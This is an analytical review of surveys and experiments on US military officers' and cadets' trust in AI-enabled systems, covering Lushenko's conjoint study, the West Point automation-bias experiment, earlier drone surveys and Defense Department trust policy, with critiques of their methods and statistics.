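# Surveys of US military officers' trust in AI, and whether distrust limits adoption

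## What the surveys ask and why the answers might matter for adoption

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed US military officers and students training to become officers about their trust in military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). The surveys bear on a dispute over why the US armed forces are adopting AI slowly. Some people blame distrust, saying that operators leave systems switched off when they doubt them. Others blame policy and procurement, meaning the rules, reviews and contracts that a system has to get through before it reaches operators.

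The military already uses a good deal of AI. The Defense Department counted 378 uses of it in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Yet Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, maintains that it has historically deployed too little, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The two explanations for the shortfall, distrust and process, point to nearly opposite remedies. If distrust is the obstacle, the department should test its systems harder and show operators the results, but if process is the obstacle, more testing may worsen the shortfall.

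### Trust, reliance and adoption

A battalion might receive a target-recognition aid, software that scans drone video and marks what it classes as enemy vehicles. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project since 2017, does this kind of work for military commands. The aid is a decision-support system, which means it makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a human.

Trust is a person's stated belief that a system will reliably perform as expected. An officer in the battalion who rates the aid at four, on a scale from one (strong distrust) to five (strong trust), has only stated her trust. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, goes slightly further in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), describing trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives it as reliable. But his survey question asked officers only for the rating.

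Support means approving of the military's adoption of the aid. An officer might support the purchase because rival armies are buying similar software, yet doubt that this version can tell a tank from a tractor. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), a study of civilians, similarly measured Americans' support for the use of force separately from their trust in the system.

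Reliance is whether the officer follows, ignores or overrides the aid's advice. She can err by following the aid when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or by rejecting it when it is right, which they call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of aversion. They say the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

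More trust is therefore not always better. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. If the aid finds nine vehicles in ten by day and five in ten in fog, calibrated trust is lower in fog. Without the aid's performance record, nobody can tell whether the officer's rating of four is calibrated.

Assurance is the testing, evaluation and oversight meant to show that the aid works as intended and within the rules. Adoption has three steps: someone decides to buy or approve the aid, the battalion receives it, and the staff use it regularly. An aid can complete the first two steps and still go unused.

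### The chain from testing to use

The claim that distrust limits adoption depends on three causal steps. First, assurance has to raise trust, so that an officer who learns of good test results trusts the aid more. Second, trust has to raise reliance, so that she acts on the aid's markings more often. Third, reliance has to lead to adoption, so that the aid becomes routine in the battalion and the Army orders it for others because officers like her act on its markings.

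Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. The officer may never see a test report. She may trust the aid but not use it because her commander forbids it, or distrust it but use it under orders. Lushenko concedes that officers "may have no choice but to adopt AI" when their superiors direct it. Timing also limits the last link, because the aid is bought and delivered before the battalion first uses it. The battalion's reliance on the aid can affect regular use and later purchases, but it cannot explain the original decision to buy.

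Trust could also affect that decision more directly. Senior officers have some say in which technologies the services develop and how units train with them, so their opinion of the aid might influence a purchase long before a battalion tries it. This is partly why Lushenko surveyed war college students, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals. In a January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, he added that distrust can undermine a system already in service, for instance by slowing the approval of targets.

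### Warfighter trust as department policy

The Defense Department built much of this reasoning into its 2022 *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which made "warfighter trust" its second tenet. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording. The department was to build trust through education and training, and through a testing and evaluation framework that included real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. GAO describes the overall goal as faster adoption within legal and ethical limits. The department's reasoning thus runs from assurance to trust to adoption, and the tenet does not treat reliance separately.

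The concern predates the strategy. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who work at an Army armaments laboratory, trace it to 2012 and 2016 reports by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. In 2023 the department also founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and the laboratory carried out its study of soldiers for that center.

By late 2026 the 2022 strategy was still in use but had lost much of its standing. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy on January 9 under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". One section redefines responsible AI and calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the department now means to eliminate. The new strategy also provides for a Barrier Removal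 Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Yet GAO's auditors, writing nine months later, still treated responsible AI as the department's approach and recommended that the department address staffing for it. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told the auditors that AI projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). In November the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the work, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. Experts urged the renamed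 office to publish as much about itself as the old one had (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### The drone surveys of 2014 and 2015

Before the surveys about AI, researchers had asked American troops whether they trusted drones. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, two scholars of international security, surveyed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who supply them with targeting information. They asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in a range of combat scenarios.

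Respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft, especially when troops were in danger. Almost 90 percent preferred them when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high, though Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) dispute this figure in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, put the share at 63 percent in scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot inside than ten flown remotely. Macdonald and Schneider concluded in *Foreign Affairs* that better drones would not solve the problem, because troops wanted a pilot who shared the danger.

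In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, a reply to critics, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. Their "confidence" is close to what the later AI surveys call trust, while their "trust" is closer to reliance. Comparisons between the drone surveys and the AI surveys have to account for this difference in terms.

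Macdonald and Schneider also looked for signs that experience increases trust, and found little evidence. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who had not. The average respondent had worked with drones in 20 percent of controls. Those above the average liked drones slightly more, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten if experience made no difference (p = .308). Contact with drone crews was also associated with a difference in the expected direction, but it was not significant (p = .1146). They took both results as hints that training could help, but the results are too weak to support that.

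Askonas and Howard, who was once a controller with the Marines, attribute the distrust to unfamiliarity. Few armed drones had been available outside special operations units before about 2010, and the Marines' aviation arm still had none, so most controllers had seldom trained with one. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, likewise predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

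Anderson and colleagues, a team that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, criticized Macdonald and Schneider's method. They pointed out that fires observers are not certified to control air strikes, and that about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, with loyalties to crewed aviation. Macdonald and Schneider had recruited by snowball sampling, in which respondents refer other respondents, and this can produce a sample made up of friends. They had also not recorded who belonged to special operations units, where experience with drones was concentrated.

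The pilots also cited the combat record, arguing that if trust is willingness to use a drone, controllers plainly had it. In the fighting against the Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, over 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger-close" missions, some within 25 meters of friendly troops. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles, about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes there.

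These figures are good evidence of reliance but weaker evidence of trust, because controllers often had few alternatives. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the bombs that fighters usually carry are too large to drop that close to friendly troops, so a controller in a city might call for a Reaper whether or not he trusted it. The overall record is also ambiguous. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but accounted for about 7 percent of strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. The pilots say this gap arose because drone crews found many targets that other aircraft then hit.

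Macdonald and Schneider published their academic article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019, after this exchange. The exchange showed how far survey answers can diverge from usage records, and that drone use could spread during a war even though many of the people requesting drones said they would prefer something else. It did not establish whether controllers distrusted drones. Drones are also only loosely comparable to AI, because a Reaper has a human pilot, and a controller who distrusts a Reaper may distrust that unfamiliar pilot rather than the technology.

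### Polls, single scenarios and conjoint experiments

An opinion poll asks everyone the same questions and reports the share who gave each answer. Pollsters may find that officers who know more about AI trust an AI aid more, but they cannot tell whether the knowledge produced the trust. In a survey experiment, the researcher varies the question at random. For example, a randomly chosen half of a group of captains might read that the aid has completed two years of testing, while the other half read that testing continues. If average trust then differs by more than chance would produce, the sentence about testing caused the difference. Macdonald and Schneider's comparisons by experience could not isolate cause in this way, because nobody had assigned controllers at random to work with drones.

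In the simplest design, each respondent reads one scenario and answers once. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, but testing several features requires many respondents. Five features with three levels each make 243 scenarios, too many for the number of students at a war college. A conjoint experiment needs fewer respondents because each one rates several profiles, whose features all vary at random. Lushenko gave each officer nine profiles of a hypothetical AI-enabled system, built from nine features that included its precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the regulation it fell under. Nearly 100 officers produced over 800 ratings.

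Researchers summarize such ratings with marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs). A marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles with the same level of one feature, whatever their other features. For example, profiles in which a human supervises the aid might average 3.5 on the five-point scale, and profiles with full autonomy 2.9. An AMCE is the average change in rating when one feature switches from a baseline level to another. If every combination of features is equally likely, the AMCE of switching from supervision to full autonomy is the difference between the two marginal means, or −0.6. Lushenko converts the scale to run from zero to one, so a rating of four becomes 0.75 and a drop of 0.6 becomes a drop of 0.15.

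The design has drawbacks. Random assembly produces some strange systems, and Lushenko mentions a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Nine ratings from one officer also carry less information than one rating from each of nine officers, so Lushenko has to adjust his margins of error for the repetition. A profile also presents precision as a fact, whereas the officer in the battalion would have to work it out from test reports and her own use of the aid. The ratings show how a system's properties affect trust, but not what an officer would do with its advice.

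The main American surveys measured different things and sampled different groups. None of the samples represents the US military as a whole. Lushenko calls his war college officers a convenience sample, and the cadets have not yet served as officers.

| Sample | Date | Method | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges | October 2023 | Conjoint experiment | Trust in a hypothetical AI-enabled system, on a five-point scale | Lushenko |
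| Nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities | November 2023 | Conjoint experiment, extended from the war colleges | Trust, as above | Modern War Institute |
| 236 cadets at West Point | May 2025 | Aircraft-identification task with randomly varied advice | Reliance: whether a cadet changed an answer after advice; also general trust in AI | Kahn and colleagues |
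| 114 soldiers at six Army events | Published 2025 | Questionnaires, focus groups and recordings around exercises and demonstrations | Trust in particular systems, mainly armed drones and four-legged robots; reliance in a virtual exercise | Mezzacappa and colleagues |

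## What makes officers trust or distrust a military AI system

The fullest evidence on what officers look for in an AI system comes from a conjoint experiment Lushenko ran at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most of the officers were aged 36 to 55 and had long careers. Lushenko considers them a hard test for AI because senior officers may start out distrustful, since new technologies can threaten a service's established missions.

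### Nine profiles of an imaginary system

Each officer read about a large war against a rival of similar strength, in which the US Army adopts a new military technology that uses AI. The officers then read a profile describing how the Army used the technology and the results, and rated their trust in the technology.

The survey software built each profile by drawing one level of each of nine features at random:

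- platform: ground, air or space
- purpose: strikes, intelligence collection, communications relay or protection
- precision: moderate, substantial or maximum
- autonomy: manual operation, full autonomy, or "mixed-initiative" control, in which humans keep some of the control
- civilian deaths: from 0–2 upward
- friendly soldiers saved: from 0–2 upward
- contribution to the mission: low, medium or high
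- regulation: none, domestic or international
- another country using the technology: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia

One officer might read about an unregulated, fully autonomous strike aircraft with maximum precision that kills 20 to 22 civilians, saves 200 to 220 soldiers, contributes a great deal to the mission, and is also used by French forces. The next profile might describe a ground system that relays communications. The nine features did not include whether anyone had tested the system, which other experiments examine.

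The officers gave over 800 ratings, so each level of a three-level feature appeared in roughly 270 and each of the six countries in about 135. Lushenko registered his plan in advance and checked whether respondents were paying attention. He also showed them one scenario twice, before and after the nine profiles, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time. This suggests they were not answering carelessly, although some may have remembered their first answer.

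### How much each feature mattered

The table gives the main AMCEs with their baselines. Lushenko reports the AMCEs on his zero-to-one scale. The last column shows each one multiplied by four, which converts it to points on the original scale.

| Feature | Baseline | Compared level | Effect, 0–1 scale | Effect, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | Highest level | −0.31 | −1.2 |
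| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | Mixed control | Full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Platform | Air | Ground or space | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Other country using it | Saudi Arabia | Any of the other five | No clear effect | No clear effect |

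Civilian deaths had nearly three times the effect of any other factor in the table. If the effects add up, a system with the highest level of civilian deaths would need maximum precision, international regulation, an intelligence mission and a high contribution to the mission (0.32 combined) to make up for them. Israeli personnel showed a similar sensitivity in two more realistic experiments. The 2,015 participants worked with a replica of a real targeting system and were averse to its advice, especially when collateral damage was high (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

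The size of the effect raises doubt about what the officers were rating. Lushenko separates trust in a system's performance from judgments about rightful conduct. But a system that kills many civilians may do so predictably. Officers who gave it a low rating may have suspected a malfunction or thought the Army should not use it, and the ratings don't show which. Lushenko wrote in his 2024 article for the Modern War Institute that moral considerations greatly shape trust, which suggests that some of the ratings express disapproval.

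Officers also gave weight to the lives of US soldiers. Profiles that saved the fewest soldiers averaged 0.58. Lushenko reports that soldiers saved and civilians killed have opposite effects of similar size when either number reaches 200 to 220, though civilian deaths matter more overall. (He also reports an effect of 0.04 for the lowest level of soldiers saved, but that level is his baseline and cannot have an effect of its own, so the figure presumably belongs to another level.) In the written comments, one officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers, but distrusted any system that could cause a thousand or more civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers.

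Precision raised trust mainly at the top of the range. Average trust was 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial and 0.70 at maximum. These figures probably understate how much precision would raise trust in practice. The software drew precision and civilian deaths independently, so a maximally precise system was as likely as any other to be described as killing large numbers of civilians. A real improvement in precision should also reduce civilian deaths, which would raise trust further.

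Officers rated mixed control highest, at 0.68, and full autonomy lowest, at 0.59. Manual operation also scored below mixed control, so the results do not show that officers wanted as much human control as possible. Some comments were firmer than these averages suggest, and one officer said that AI should never make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

In 2024 Lushenko wrote that trust falls "sharply" when machines carry out lethal operations autonomously. Lushenko reports a drop in trust of 0.12 (p < .01), or about half a point, for strikes carried out with full autonomy. That is noticeable, but it is less than half the effect of the highest number of civilian deaths and only slightly larger than the drop for full autonomy in general. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

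The ratings did not support two of Lushenko's predictions. He had expected officers to trust ground systems most, because leaders give more weight to vivid information and ground combat is especially vivid. He had also expected them to place more trust in technologies that adversaries were using. One officer wrote that the domain "was unimportant". The experiment compared only three platforms, so it would probably have detected an effect of platform as large as that of regulation.

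The finding on other countries is less certain. With about 135 ratings for each country, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of mission contribution. The average effect could also be near zero because officers reacted in opposite ways. Some wrote that they had less confidence in a technology that adversaries used, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures to it. Others may have seen Chinese adoption as a reason to keep up.

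### Are the officers skeptical?

Lushenko's summaries emphasize doubt. In the Modern War Institute article, he says that service members "can be skeptical" of operating alongside AI. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), the version that the Brookings Institution republished, opens with a summary in which service members "question the merits" of working in teams with machines. In the 2026 article, he argues that other scholars wrongly assume troops will suspend their skepticism.

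The averages give a different impression when converted back to the original five-point scale. That scale runs from one to five, so a marginal mean of *m* equals 1 + 4*m*. The mean for full autonomy, 0.59, becomes 3.4. The mean for maximum precision, 0.70, becomes 3.8, and the mean for the highest level of civilian deaths, 0.47, becomes 2.9.

The midpoint of the scale is three, so officers on average leaned toward trusting even fully autonomous systems. Only one average quoted in Lushenko's text, the one for the highest civilian deaths, is below the midpoint, and its 95 percent confidence interval (0.43 to 0.50) just reaches the midpoint of 0.50 on the rescaled 0–1 range. Adding back the effect of 0.31 gives an average of about 0.78 for profiles with 0–2 civilian deaths, or 4.1 on the original scale.

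The average of all the ratings was about 0.64, or just over 3.5. This estimate is the mean of the averages for the three levels of precision (0.59, 0.62 and 0.70), which were equally likely to appear in a profile. If these officers really were a hard test, as Lushenko says, that average is fairly high. It is also difficult to reconcile with his statement that officers typically trust only systems that contribute a great deal to the mission and save more than 200 to 220 soldiers, since profiles that saved two soldiers at most still averaged 3.3.

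There is still some reason to call the officers "skeptical". An average of 3.5 is lukewarm, and it can hide individuals who distrust nearly everything. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", while conceding that AI would be a big part of the future. The officers also weren't asked to rate a comparable system without AI, and 3.5 would be low if they would have given an ordinary missile 4.5.

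The averages also depend on which profiles the officers saw. The software showed the highest level of civilian deaths as often as the lowest, though no service would knowingly buy a system that killed so many civilians. Profiles closer to what the Army might buy would probably have scored higher, and a set of only strike systems would probably have scored lower. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how much officers trust military AI. "Conditional" describes the results better than "skeptical", because the same officers' average rating ranged from about 4.1 to 2.9 depending on how many civilians a system killed.

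In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko goes further and says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust. Testing that claim requires measuring both support and trust, which a separate experiment does and this one does not.

The officers rated their trust, so an AMCE here is a change in the average rating. Lushenko describes it as a change in the probability that officers trust a system, which would be correct if they had answered yes or no. An effect of −0.31 means that the average rating fell by 1.2 points, not that 31 percent fewer officers trusted the system. The average would fall that far if about three-quarters of the officers lowered their ratings by one point and the rest by two. It would also fall that far if 31 percent went from strong trust to strong distrust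 and nobody else changed their rating, which would be a very different problem for commanders.

### Oversight, international or American

Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, which he had predicted would produce the most trust. It raised ratings by 0.09 compared with no regulation (p < .01). But profiles under international regulation averaged 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66. This difference, equal to 0.04 points on the five-point scale, was not statistically significant. Officers preferred some oversight to none, but there is little sign that they cared whether it was international or American.

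Some officers did care whether oversight was international. One wrote that they trusted US regulation but wanted international oversight to ensure compliance with international law. Another wrote only that a lack of oversight had lowered trust "significantly", and the averages fit this comment better. Lushenko advises policymakers to explain how US policy on autonomous systems agrees with or departs from international law. This may well be worth doing for other reasons, but going by these figures, domestic rules would gain almost exactly as much trust.

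Lushenko's finding about Congress is weaker still. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI rated it 0.14 higher, and he concludes that authorization by Congress enhances trust. But congressional approval was not one of the nine features. He asked about it after the officers had rated the profiles, so the result compares officers who hold different opinions about Congress's role and may differ in many other ways. The result is also significant only at the 10 percent level he uses, not at the usual 5 percent.

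### Battlefield or war room

In January 2024, Lushenko presented the fieldwork as a study of trust in AI "on the battlefield". By June 2025, in a conference abstract for the British International Studies Association, Lushenko presented the same fieldwork as a study of trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making". The 2026 article also uses the later description.

The later version suits the article's venue, a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, whose editors want researchers to pay more attention to AI in the war room. Erskine and Miller (2026) present Lushenko's paper as the first experimental evidence on trust in AI during strategic deliberations in their introduction to the issue, *Computer says, “war”*.

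The officers, however, read about Army forces adopting a technology in a war already under way. They saw its platform, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. Neither the prompt nor the nine features mentioned a president deciding whether to fight, or an AI system advising on deterrence or on how to end a war.

Lushenko replies that attitudes are "scalable", meaning they carry across the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. Senior officers have to connect battlefield actions to strategic aims, so they may apply the same considerations at each level. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Lushenko also cites research in which service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which is a reason not to assume the results apply at every level. He invites scholars who disagree to run the right test, which is to add explicitly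 strategic scenarios to his survey.

He also cites a survey of senior British officers, who he says consider much the same factors when judging AI at all three levels. But that survey, reported in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise human performance above normal limits, not AI. The study used nine focus groups and a web survey of 43 serving personnel to ask how important and appropriate participants found nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy and international law.

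The principles include international law and accountability, which overlaps somewhat with Lushenko's results. But Miron and colleagues did not measure trust in AI or vary the features of a system, and their study cannot show that attitudes to AI generalize across levels of war or countries.

The battlefield reading is more useful for the dispute over adoption, because the systems that operators supposedly leave switched off are target-recognition aids and drones. These resemble Lushenko's profiles much more than advice to a president does.

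### What the sample can and cannot support

Random assignment lets Lushenko identify what caused these officers to give higher or lower ratings, but it doesn't show that other people would respond the same way. A sergeant or lieutenant who would operate the system might rate it differently.

The answers are also three years old. The officers took the survey eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Lushenko measured their trust only once. He cites research in which users start out trusting AI and lose that trust as it makes mistakes, so officers may not have become more favorable as they grew more familiar with AI after 2023. The survey also didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

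Lushenko defends the stranger profiles on the ground that military planners also work with missing information, but this is not very convincing. A planner who does not know how precise a system is has a different problem from an officer who reads that a communications relay has killed hundreds of civilians. Officers had to invent a story to make sense of such a profile, and they may have invented different ones. The problem is worst for combinations like non-lethal purposes with mass casualties, and it is another reason to put more weight on the large effects than on the small ones.

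### Cadets were more trusting

Nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps took Lushenko's survey in November 2023. They gave over 4,000 ratings, about five times as many as the officers had.

The cadets trusted AI more than the officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which would more often mistake something harmless for a target, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko denies that this is misplaced optimism, and it does look more like they were accepting lower accuracy for the sake of mission success. He gives no figures for either difference, so they could be small or large.

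Lushenko suggests a generational explanation, calling the cadets "digital natives", but the groups differ in more than age. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and few could have been held responsible for a strike that hit the wrong people. They may become more cautious with rank and experience, in which case the gap would be a poor guide to the attitudes of officers in the 2040s. In his 2026 article, Lushenko also cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 are skeptical of AI, which fits poorly with a simple generational explanation. In a separate paper on cadets, he and Sparrow examine attitudes to different kinds of AI-enabled warfare.

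More trust among cadets may not be good for the services that will employ them. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. A cadet who accepts false positives for the sake of the mission might be making a sound military judgment or underrating the harm. Which is true depends on how often the system is wrong and what happens when it is, and a cadet can learn very little about either from a profile that lists "moderate precision".

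## Whether testing and assurance raise trust and use

The most direct evidence on assurance comes from an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, because they told respondents about testing, whereas Lushenko did not tell officers whether the systems they rated had been tested. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a task, an adviser and a sentence about how much testing the adviser had been through, then recorded what the cadets did with the advice. They did not ask how much the cadets trusted the adviser, so the experiment can show whether assurance changes reliance, but not whether it does so by changing trust.

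### The West Point experiment

Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. Cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft. In the last five rounds, which were harder, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

The cadet gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed the answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice. Cadets read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that its testing and training were still going on. Kahn and colleagues randomized the type of adviser, the description of its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

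Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read about extensive testing, compared with 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way (p < 0.001). They changed 6.5 percent of answers after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human. This difference was not significant, so the cadets showed no special distrust of AI.

The label claiming extensive testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, but that rate was low to begin with. Each label appeared in about 1,040 rounds, so the claim produced about 40 extra changes. Cadets kept their first answer in more than nine out of ten rounds, whichever label they saw.

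The label also combined testing, which only measures how good an adviser is, with training, which can improve it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The label didn't include any test results either, so cadets who gave more weight to a "tested" adviser had to assume that it had done well.

The adviser was wrong equally often whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, so the experiment measures the effect of saying that an adviser has been tested. Officers who rely more on aids with that label will make fewer mistakes if those aids really are more accurate, but more if a program office attaches the label to a poor aid. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It is a sensible habit, but in this task it did not match the cadets' trust to the adviser's accuracy.

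Kahn and colleagues also report two different sets of switching rates without explaining the difference. The paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the public, while its table of descriptive statistics gives 14 and 23 percent. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, so they might include only the changes that followed one kind of advice, right or wrong. If they include only changes after wrong advice, the label's measured effect would consist entirely of extra mistakes.

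### Bad advice followed and good advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI, 0–1 scale | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
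| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, as reported | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Automation bias here means changing to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues counted it only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592. A regression limited to rounds with wrong advice gives higher rates for both groups, but the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

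The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are too high for that. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the person, and the paper reports 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the reported number is 1,592. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person.

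This badly distorts the aversion figure. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. For all of these to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine of every ten of those 258 rounds, yet during practice they were right 77 percent of the time. Most of the 229 were probably cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. If they did as well as during practice, the AI could have corrected a wrong answer in only about 60 rounds.

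So the experiment does not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does and that they reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that someone who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it.

### Was it the cadets' training?

*Defense One* reported on the experiment in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The experiment did not test whether training has that effect, because it did not randomly assign cadets to receive training. The article also quotes Horowitz, who is more careful and calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

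Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training. They all attended one selective American academy, West Point, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. They also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The task does not require such knowledge, but using chatbots may have changed how readily people accept a machine's answer.

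Skill is another possible explanation. The public got 52 percent of practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the cadets' advantage remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, age and sex. The regression also adjusts for an index of knowledge of and experience with AI, and neither that index nor general trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If West Point's teaching about AI explained the cadets' advantage, one would expect the index to account for some of it.

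A general trust score of this kind is a poor guide to what someone will do with a particular piece of advice. Cadets and the public scored almost the same on general trust, yet the public changed answers nearly twice as often. Despite their similar scores, the groups also held different views of AI. Cadets were more likely to find it exciting, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public on balance agreed.

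The results on assurance were more discouraging in the larger survey from which the public sample came. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the task with about 9,000 adults. The "extensive testing" label raised switching by less than two percentage points. It had little effect on people with below-average trust in AI and considerably more on those with above-average trust. If officers are similar, news of good test results will mostly persuade those who already trust AI more than average.

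### Soldiers and weapons that break

Soldiers learn how reliable real equipment is by using it. The Army's main attempt to study this is the Armaments Center's work for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. When the trust center began, no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

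Mezzacappa and colleagues studied 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at events that ranged from a tabletop wargame with 13 soldiers to live-fire trials with 24. At the larger exercises, soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after missions. Comparing their answers could show whether a briefing or actual use changes trust more. The researchers also spent a month with one unit and attached recorders and cameras to soldiers' uniforms. They built a virtual battlefield with the terrain and errors of the earlier exercises, and measured both trust and reliance among 26 soldiers there.

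One live-fire trial came close to directly testing whether performance raises trust. Eighteen soldiers used an armed drone in three groups, and the drone's success rate differed between groups. The trial ended when all three drones had broken. In another trial, a four-legged robot with a gun malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers were able to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

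Mezzacappa and colleagues published these methods in 2025 without results on trust. Their questionnaire was written for combat and included questions about whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. When they analyzed which answers went together, one of the four groups of questions made little sense as a measure of trust, and they concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. Some questions also asked two things at once. The Army thus has a large archive on soldiers' trust but, on the published evidence, no settled way of scoring it.

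A companion study, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), asked soldiers what information they would want before using an autonomous weapon. Those who would have to make the decision wanted direct experience of the weapon in varied and difficult conditions. Next they valued the accounts of soldiers who had such experience. They also wanted test results from third parties with no stake in the outcome. The cadets received only a sentence saying that someone had tested the system, which would not meet any of these requests.

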